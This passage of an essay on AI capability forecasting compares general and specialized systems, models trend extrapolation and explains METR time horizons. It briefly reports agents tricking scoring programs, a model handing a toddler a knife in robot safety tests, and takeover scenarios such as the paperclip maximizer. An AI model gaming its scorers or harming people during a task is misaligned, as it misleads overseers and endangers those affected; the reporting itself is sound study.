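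Robots are one test of this, because training on text gives a model little direct practice at moving things. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models' strengths transfer to controlling several robot bodies, including a real four-legged robot. In these Anthropic tests, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves. They do better with higher-level control. The Decoder reports that CaP-Agent0, a system that writes its own robot-control code from low-level building blocks, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. It also did about as well as π0.5, a model trained specifically for robots, on a test with moved objects and reworded instructions.

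Narrow systems still have great successes, such as Ball's example of AlphaFold2. But general models are now producing results in the same field. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, a protein shell that can deliver gene therapies, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. In this case, a general model has supplied a specialized tool that biologists could use to design capsids faster and more cheaply.

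### What each option costs

Howard's claim that universal AI has no cost advantage can be expressed algebraically. Suppose a dedicated program costs *F* to build and *s* each time it runs, while a general model costs *g* per use. After *n* uses, the program has cost *F* + *sn* and the model has cost *gn*. If *g* is greater than *s*, the program is cheaper once *n* exceeds *F*/(*g* − *s*).

Suppose *F* is $5,000 for a programmer's work, *s* is $0.0001 and *g* is $0.05. The value of *g* is realistic. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so reading 1,000 tokens and writing another 1,000 costs 4.8 cents. With these values, the program becomes cheaper after about 100,000 uses. If a general model writes the program for $50, the break-even point falls to about 1,000 uses.

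| Number of uses | General model every time | Program by a programmer | Program by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 | $5,000 | $50 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $5,001 | $51 |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $5,100 | $150 |

Howard is right by a wide margin about a task that comes up a million times, but for one that comes up a hundred times, the general model is cheapest even when a model could write the program. This matters because there are so many rare tasks. If a company had 10,000 different small jobs that each came up 100 times, separate programs would cost about $500,000 even at $50 apiece, while the general model would do all of the jobs for $50,000. So the claim that narrow systems will handle the tasks left over by ordinary software fails on cost.

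Cheaper general models do not necessarily replace special-purpose code. If programmers still write the code for $5,000 and the general model's price falls to half a cent per use, the break-even point rises to about a million uses. But if a model writes the code, the code gets cheaper too. A program that takes as much model time to write as 1,000 ordinary uses will pay for itself after roughly 1,000 uses, whatever the price per use.

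Special-purpose code spreads because general models exist. Ordinary programs could do an even larger share of the world's computing in 2028 than they do now, but that would not be evidence that general models were unnecessary, since they might have written most of the new programs.

The calculation leaves out some costs. A person may have to check the program, and a day of an engineer's time costs much more than $50. The program may also need rewriting when the task changes, so what matters is how often people use it between changes. It may also fail on unusual cases, which it could pass to the general model. If it passes on a tenth of its cases, the break-even point rises only from about 100,000 uses to 111,000, so a company has good reason to use both.

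The same reasoning applies inside an agent. Many of its steps are simple and repetitive, such as sorting messages into categories, and a small model can do them for less. Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 for using small specialized language models in agents. According to TheZvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, such as classification and routing, and Opus 5.5 for most other tasks. TheZvi would save Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long work. This is a good argument against using the largest model for everything, but the approach depends on somebody having built a larger model for the hard steps.

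### General models against robot specialists

Robot control is a demanding test of premise 3, because companies and universities have built dozens of systems specifically for it. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares systems on a fixed set of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks for two-armed robots. Some tasks require precise movements, others memory, many steps in sequence or an understanding of unfamiliar instructions. In July, the best of 30 specialized systems succeeded in 8.8% of its simulated attempts, while human experts steering the simulated robot succeeded in 76%. On the real robots, the best specialized system succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts and the human experts in 100%.

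OpenAI did not build GPT-6 Astra to control robots, but *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that in September it succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 simulated attempts, which put it above all 40 systems in the public ranking. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% with the same controls, so the improvement came from the model. Astra also scored 28.97 out of 100 on RoboDojo's other measure, which runs higher than the success rate.

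In November, Anthropic published figures of 64.9% for Fable 5.2, 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times. These are probably scores rather than success rates, since Astra's figure is close to its earlier score. The comparable scores are about 80 for the human experts and 13 for the best specialized system in July. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 had improved even on robot tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do.

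General models also outperform specialized systems on other tests. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives Astra a success rate of 57.1%, compared with 42.9% for the best specialized system listed. The comparison did not hold computing costs equal, and Astra reached 69.2% with ten times the budget. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several benchmarks into an index, placed general language models first and second on 23 November, ahead of every dedicated robot-control system.

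These rankings depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on RoboDojo tasks that required some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements, where the strongest specialized models were better. A couple more precision tasks might have put another system first. Astra also held first place only briefly. Anthropic claimed only that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built for robots, which suggests that at least one specialized system was still ahead.

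Special-purpose controllers have the advantage in speed and cost. Laurente-Ticong reports that in the experiment with three bottles, the better control software cut the cost of an attempt from $164.34 to $12.72, which is still expensive for standing up some bottles. A specialized controller that cost $100,000 to develop and almost nothing to run would be cheaper after about 8,000 attempts, which a busy factory might get through in days. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. But Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it entirely possible that one large model would eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement.

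*VICTR* (2026) describes a possible compromise. Its researchers let Astra control a pair of robot arms for one to three seconds at a time, pausing after each burst so it could look and plan again. They judged it already capable as a planner but found that robot-specific systems were still better at physical execution. They suggested distillation, which here means training small models that run locally to reproduce what large ones do. The specialized system would then be derived from a general one, as with the $50 program.

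General models can also be less predictable when controlling a robot than in conversation. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. A buyer would still have reason to prefer a machine that can only weld. Specialized robots already manufacture goods and drive passengers around, whereas ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, written after the main academic conference on robot learning in November, concluded that general-purpose robots were still a long way off.

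So specialized systems keep an advantage in tasks that are physical, precise and constantly repeated. That is a much narrower range of tasks than Howard, or Dubhashi and Lappin, described in 2017, and it gives companies no reason to stop building general models for everything else.

### The remaining tasks and the danger of narrow systems

Even if special-purpose software handled 99% of all tasks, the other 1% could include designing a virus or taking over a power company's network. Explosives are dangerous even though builders do most of their work without them. The remaining tasks also include many that companies pay the highest wages for, so companies could still have a strong incentive to build general systems.

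Premise 3 also assumes that narrow systems are safe, but they can be dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon doesn't need artificial general intelligence, only a model with powerful biological abilities, even if it can do nothing else. The same goes for large-scale cyberattacks. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear help in the laboratory is only mildly reassuring here, because it did not test experts.

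Transformer makes an exception for loss of control, which it says does depend on general intelligence. This is plausible for the extreme case of a system that outmanoeuvres everyone trying to stop it, since translation software, for example, has no means of resisting its owners. But people are safe from such software because its abilities are narrow, and a narrow goal would not protect them in the same way. In a well-known thought experiment that Dubhashi and Lappin discuss, a superintelligent machine has the single goal of making paper clips and uses every available resource for it, including people. They dismiss the scenario as a mere logical possibility, but it illustrates the difference between narrow abilities and a narrow goal.

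If all AI systems were narrow, loss of control would therefore be less of a danger, but much of the danger from misuse would remain. Rules that applied only to general-purpose models would not cover a specialized protein-design system that an expert could use to make a pathogen more dangerous.

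## When a trend is a sound guide to the future

In 2017, Howard mistakenly treated one year's products as a guide to those of later years. The trajectory argument relies instead on past improvement as a guide to future improvement, which could also be a mistake. How reliably past improvement predicts future improvement is a general question about forecasting, and researchers have tested it on products very different from AI, including polystyrene and milk.

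### Level, rate and change in the rate

A changing quantity has a level (how large it is now), a rate of change (how fast it is growing or shrinking) and a change in that rate (whether growth is speeding up or slowing down). People often answer a claim about one of these with evidence about another. For example, "it still can't do my job" is about the level, and "it improved a lot this year" is about the rate.

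Whether progress is slowing can depend on how growth is measured. Suppose a measure of ability rises over three years from 100 to 150, then to 210, then to 273. Its yearly gain increases from 50 points to 60 to 63, but its percentage growth falls from 50% to 40% to 30%. Even if growth then stayed at 30% a year, the measure would double in less than three years.

### The no-change forecast

Anyone who says "It can't do this now, so don't worry" is assuming that AI's abilities will stay at their present level. That is a forecast of no change, and it needs a defence like any other forecast.

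A forecast of no change is sometimes right. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* A forecast in 1890 that coal would cost the same in the early 21st century would have been about right. The same forecast for solar panels would have been badly wrong. In 2013 money, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Nobody could have used a single year's prices to tell which of the two would become so much cheaper.

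The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, held his fellow pessimists to a similar standard. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he discussed a critic who wanted to stop British funding for AI research because past optimism had always ended in disappointment. The critic's only explanation for the failures was that the number of combinations a program has to search grows exponentially. Dreyfus pointed out that better programs might soon learn to skip most of those combinations. He thought his own pessimism was better founded, because he had given reasons why AI would fail at the points where it did. By that standard, a sceptic who lists things that AI can't do also has to explain what stops it from learning to do them.

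### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also raised the strongest objection to extending a trend, which he called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that early successes lie on a continuous path to true AI, so that every improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

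Climbing trees does nothing to solve the problems of space travel, so a monkey's climbing record is no guide to whether it will reach the moon, even if the record is accurate. If the monkey climbed five metres a minute, a straight line through the data would put it on the moon in about 146 years.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, restated the objection for modern systems. She noted that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle was common sense, meaning a vast knowledge of the everyday world and the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. She added that a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name may test only a narrow version of that skill, and that a system can sometimes score well through shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that give away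 the answers. Machines had already beaten the human scores on several such benchmarks while remaining far from human ability at reading in general.

The usual reply is that the fallacy applies only where the measured quantity differs in kind from the goal. A monkey that wants a coconut does make progress by climbing. Mitchell's doubt is strong if the goal is a mind with human common sense, because there is no agreed way to measure that. But if the goal is an agent that can break into a bank's network without help, success at harder and harder break-ins is progress, however little common sense the agent has. The trajectory argument depends only on specific goals like this one.

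A reader commenting on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* argued that many intermediate systems with uses of their own lie between present AI and human-level AI, whereas only empty space lies between the Earth and the moon. Some of those systems could be dangerous too.

It is hard to tell in advance whether two things differ in kind. Calling Deep Blue a first step was a mistake, because its methods never led to a general system. GPT-3 looks much more like an early step toward one, since its successors now write software and control robots. Mitchell listed both as examples of the same fallacy. One useful sign is whether improvement carries over to tasks the measure doesn't cover, as Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2's robot control.

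### The early spread of an epidemic

People who make the trajectory argument often prefer a comparison with Covid-19. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the Go program AlphaGo, used it in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (September 2025). According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI bubble with early reactions to the virus, when commentators missed the scale of a pandemic that the trend already made obvious. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* cites claims in the press that it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China.

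That coverage judged the danger by the number of cases at the time. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. If cases doubled every five days, 300 would become about 307,000 in 50 days. Kucharski suggests that people write down their predictions and check them later, because those who avoid imagining exponential growth also tend to forget that they didn't imagine it.

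A forecaster has good reasons to extend the curve of an epidemic. Each patient infects others, so new cases rise in proportion to existing ones. The ceiling is the number of people who can catch the disease, and in early 2020 COVID-19 cases were more than 24 doublings below it. Case counts also directly measure the harm that everyone wants to avoid.

AI has no close equivalent to any of these. Its abilities grow because companies buy more chips and researchers find better methods, and either could stop if the money or the ideas ran out. Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Evaluators also have to choose what to count, and a more capable system is not in itself a harm. Besides, people picked Covid as an example after the fact. The SARS outbreak of 2003 also spread fast at first, but health authorities contained it after about 8,000 known cases. The comparison with Covid shows that a low level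 alone is not reassuring, but it gives no reason to think that AI's growth will last.

### S-curves

The common rejoinder is that exponential growth never lasts. A poster in the forum thread *Is the AGI risk getting a bit overstated?* gives the everyday version, that growth can look exponential at first and then flatten out. The simplest curve of this shape is the logistic curve. If *y* is the quantity, *L* its ceiling and *k* its initial growth rate, then

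growth per unit of time = *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*).

Dividing by *y* gives the relative growth rate, *k*(1 − *y*/*L*). This rate is 99% of its initial value when the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, 90% at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% at half the ceiling. Absolute growth keeps speeding up until that last point.

This is why early data cannot locate the ceiling. If a forecaster can measure the growth rate only to within 10%, they can't detect any slowing until the quantity has passed a tenth of its ceiling. Before that, the data fit a ceiling of ten times the present level about as well as one of ten million times. Fitting an S-curve will still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate will mostly reflect noise.

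A ceiling may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes (ln 9)/*k*, or about 3.2 times the early doubling time, and growing from a tenth to nine-tenths takes twice as long. If the early doubling time is six months, a forecaster who correctly identifies an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling should still expect a ninefold increase in just over three years.

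In the LessWrong discussion *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, one side defends the exponential as the simpler description of what is happening now. The other replies that an S-curve describes the present equally well and, unlike the exponential, isn't certain to be wrong eventually. But well before the bend, forecasts from the two curves are almost the same, so calling a trend an S-curve changes the forecast only if someone can also say where the bend is.

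People have often expected trends to level off too soon. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes how United Nations forecasters kept predicting that the fall in some countries' birth rates was about to ease, and how official forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off. In early 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania fitted levelling-off curves to AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, new models released the same day had already overtaken the forecast.

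Alexander chose these examples as mistakes in one direction, so they don't show that trends continue. He also describes one that did level off, the airspeed record. It rose as propellers gave way to turbojets and then ramjets, each with its own limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody wanted to pay for the next generation of engine. A trend can therefore continue past the limits of any one method, as long as people keep developing new ones. An engineer could have worked out the limit for ramjets, but predicting that no successor would follow required some economics.

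Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default for a process that nobody understands. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend that is *a* years old has a *b*/(*a* + *b*) chance of ending within the next *b* years. If AI's current run of progress began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. The rule is better than assuming that the trend will end now, but not by much. Its result depends on which start date is chosen, and nobody has shown that the lifetimes of technological trends fit the formula.

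### How well trends have predicted technology

Evidence from real technologies is more useful than a rule meant for cases where we know nothing. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies. For various past dates, they forecast later costs using only earlier data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

Their model is a random walk with drift. It uses the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line:

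*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here *y*ₜ is the log of the cost in year *t*. The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level rather than returning to its old trend line. To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes, multiplies the average by *τ* and adds the result to the current value.

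The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will accumulate over the next *τ* years, which contributes *σ*²*τ* to the variance of the error. Past shocks have also distorted the estimate of the drift, which therefore has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Because the forecaster multiplies that estimate by *τ*, it contributes *σ*²*τ*²/*m*. The total is

*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The two parts are equal when *τ* = *m*, which is when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. For longer forecasts, not knowing the true trend is a bigger problem than future surprises.

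For solar panels in 2013, the data covered 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *σ* of 0.15. For 2030, *τ* is 17, so the central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents a watt. The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58, so the standard error is 0.76 in log terms, a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. By this simple formula, the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 was about 1%.

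The same algebra shows when it is better to forecast no change. A no-change forecast has the same error from accumulated shocks as the trend forecast, but ignoring the drift adds *μ*²*τ*² to its average squared error. At any horizon, it therefore beats the trend forecast only if *μ* is smaller than *σ*/√*m*. For solar panels, *σ*/√*m* is 0.026, far below the drift of 0.10. For crude oil, it is about 0.015 and the estimated drift is 0.01, so a forecaster would do better to assume no change.

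The method did well on the historical data, with some qualifications. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including oil and nuclear power, and made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53, up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only the last five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for such runs raises the estimated chance that solar panels will be no cheaper by 2030 from 1% to about 5%, and gives a 95% range for their price of 2 cents to $1.13 a watt. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

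Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies makes extending a trend look somewhat more reliable than it is. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. They also took whatever records they could find, and a technology that failed early may not have left any. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and all of the data are costs or prices, so the results apply to measures of AI ability only by analogy. They are still decent evidence against the idea that extending a trend is naive. In these data, assuming that a steady improvement would continue usually gave a better forecast than assuming that the latest price would hold, though the forecast had to be a wide range to reflect the uncertainty.

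### Tests for trusting a trend

A trustworthy trend has a record that covers many years compared with the length of the forecast. With 5 yearly changes instead of 33, the solar forecast's standard error would have grown from a factor of 2.1 to a factor of 3.7. Measuring every month instead of every year would hardly have helped, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points.

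A trend is also a better guide when several measures agree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, list this as a strength of trend forecasting, because independent trend lines can confirm or challenge each other. But the measures must be independent enough that they aren't usually wrong together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up that Lafond co-wrote, compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made so far. When one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong too, in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between the two adds little support for a forecast.

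Knowing what causes a trend helps people see what could end it. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that AI companies' revenue could be growing because of an investment bubble, or because of narrow products that are useful but lead no further. Each explanation suggests a different future for that revenue. Forecasters don't strictly need to know the cause, since Farmer and Lafond made their forecasts without any information about why costs fell. Knowing it matters most when conditions change, because a forecaster who has only past data can't tell whether the new conditions will affect the trend.

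Some limits on improvement are known in advance. Coal plants turn about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity. Farmer and Lafond note that even a spectacular improvement to two-thirds would only double their output per tonne, whereas the cost of solar panels halved about every seven and a half years. Benchmarks also have a limit, because no system can score more than 100%. When scores level off near the top, ability may still be rising, but the test may have too few hard questions to measure it.

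The most important check is whether the measure is tied to the outcome people care about. Sarma and colleagues regard the link between benchmark scores and general intelligence as unclear. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, because developers can train for the test. A short record or an unknown cause only makes a forecast less certain, and growth could be faster or slower than the trend. But if the measure isn't tied to the outcome, even an accurate forecast of it is no guide to that outcome, as with the monkey's height above the ground.

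## How the growth of AI ability is measured

The trajectory argument depends on a measure of AI ability that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks don't last that long. A test can't distinguish between models that all score near 0% or all score near 100%, and models improve so fast that any one test is useful for comparing them only briefly. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

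METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, proposed a way around this in March 2025. Its method grades each task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts ten-second and ten-hour tasks on the same scale, so one chart can cover both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and the models that now write complex programs.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

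1. METR collects tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics chip, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.
2. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would.
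3. An agent built on the model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which here predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and some are much easier for the AI than others. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group.

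### Success rates above 50%

Half is a low standard for most work, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Both come from the same curve. If *h*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*₅₀)^*β*),

where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*₅₀ the fraction is 1/2, as it should be. For 80% success, 1 + (*t*/*h*₅₀)^*β* has to equal 1.25, so (*t*/*h*₅₀)^*β* = 0.25 and

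*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ × 0.25^(1/*β*).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the two horizons is 10.7, which gives a *β* of about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because the odds fall this gradually, a model can manage some day-long tasks while still failing at some that take ten minutes.

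Extending the same curve would give a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That number means little, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure reliability at that level, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs close to 99% reliability, so the headline figure is far longer than the horizon that matters to that company.

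If *β* stayed the same from model to model, the 50% and 80% horizons would grow at the same rate. They have roughly done so over the years, but not from one model to the next. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which gives a *β* of 1. In about five months, the 50% horizon had roughly tripled and the 80% horizon had grown ninefold, though some of that is probably noise.

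### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of some well-known models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The horizon rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, about 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, along with METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. By November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

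METR first estimated the doubling time in March 2025, at about seven months for models since 2019, and has since lowered the figure. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
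| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | | 17 times |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, now. This is within January's interval for models since 2023, so it isn't clear evidence that growth sped up during 2026, but it does suggest that growth had not slowed. As a rough check, an increase from 16 hours in April to a 40-hour week in September is 1.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

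A few months' difference in the doubling time has large effects. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the three main estimates lead to these figures:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| 4.3 months | 111 hours | 766 hours |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 1,625 hours |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, the first row ends at about a month of human work and the last row at about 41 weeks. These figures simply extend the trend, so they are subject to the usual errors of such forecasts.

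### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a statistical method for combining results from many benchmarks. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks, much as two tennis players who have never played each other can be ranked through shared opponents.

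The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI tracks its own models on an internal version of the index and puts their progress at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report.

A point on the index has no meaning outside it, but points can be roughly converted to time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of five points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year is one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's own figures, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conversion is based on METR's data and both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check.

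### How far off the level could be

Critics of these measures often confuse two complaints. One is that the level is wrong, so today's AI can do less than the chart suggests, and the other is that the slope is wrong, so AI is improving more slowly. If the true horizon is smaller than the published one by a constant factor *k*, the doubling time stays the same, and AI reaches any given horizon log₂(*k*) doublings later than the chart implies. If every figure is ten times too high, the delay is 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months at the November rate and 23 months at the original one. An error in the slope, by contrast, grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

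Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's tasks in their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, but called the graph's vertical axis arbitrary. How long people take to count words depends almost entirely on how many words there are, and how long they take to answer a question depends on what they already know. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, but they thought other reasonable sets of tasks could have made it 30 seconds or 20 minutes. They also wondered where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah".

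Marcus and Davis were right that the level depends on the tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This doesn't support Marcus and Davis's conclusion that nobody can use the graph to make predictions, because a measure can show growth even if its level is arbitrary. Their hypothetical range for GPT-4 spans a factor of 40, whereas the horizon on METR's tasks has grown by a factor of about 240 since GPT-4. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels.

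In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to how METR collected its human completion times. METR recruited the engineers mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and it obtained 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. It also paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin does mention METR's bonuses, which gave the opposite incentive. The fastest person to finish a task received extra pay equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. On a task that averaged four hours, the bonus was worth as much as working four hours longer, and with only about three competitors, the odds of winning it were good.

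METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but for a different reason. The people it hired averaged about five years' experience but had never seen the project. Someone who works on the same program every day would often need much less time. METR therefore treats a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

Witkin also complains that the tasks are too tidy. Their instructions are clear, nothing changes while the agent works, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. METR's original paper scored each longer task for "messiness", and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline. The newest model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the 30% figure is badly out of date, but the general point has held up. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged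 their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

He also worries that models had seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection had public solutions, which could have been in the training data. If they were, the measured horizons would be too long, and nobody knows by how much.

### Tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks their own staff give to AI agents, which allows a more direct test. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are roughly 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

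OpenAI's data come from researchers' everyday use of coding agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the company grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

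The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these percentages into horizons. With each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, the logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.

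This is the same 80% figure as Naam's, but he reached it by raising OpenAI's number, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests and the agents' tools sometimes break. The adjustment favours the AI, so his low figure doesn't depend on it. One could also test how much a larger allowance would change the result by assuming that no agent could have completed some share of the requests and recalculating the curve for the rest.

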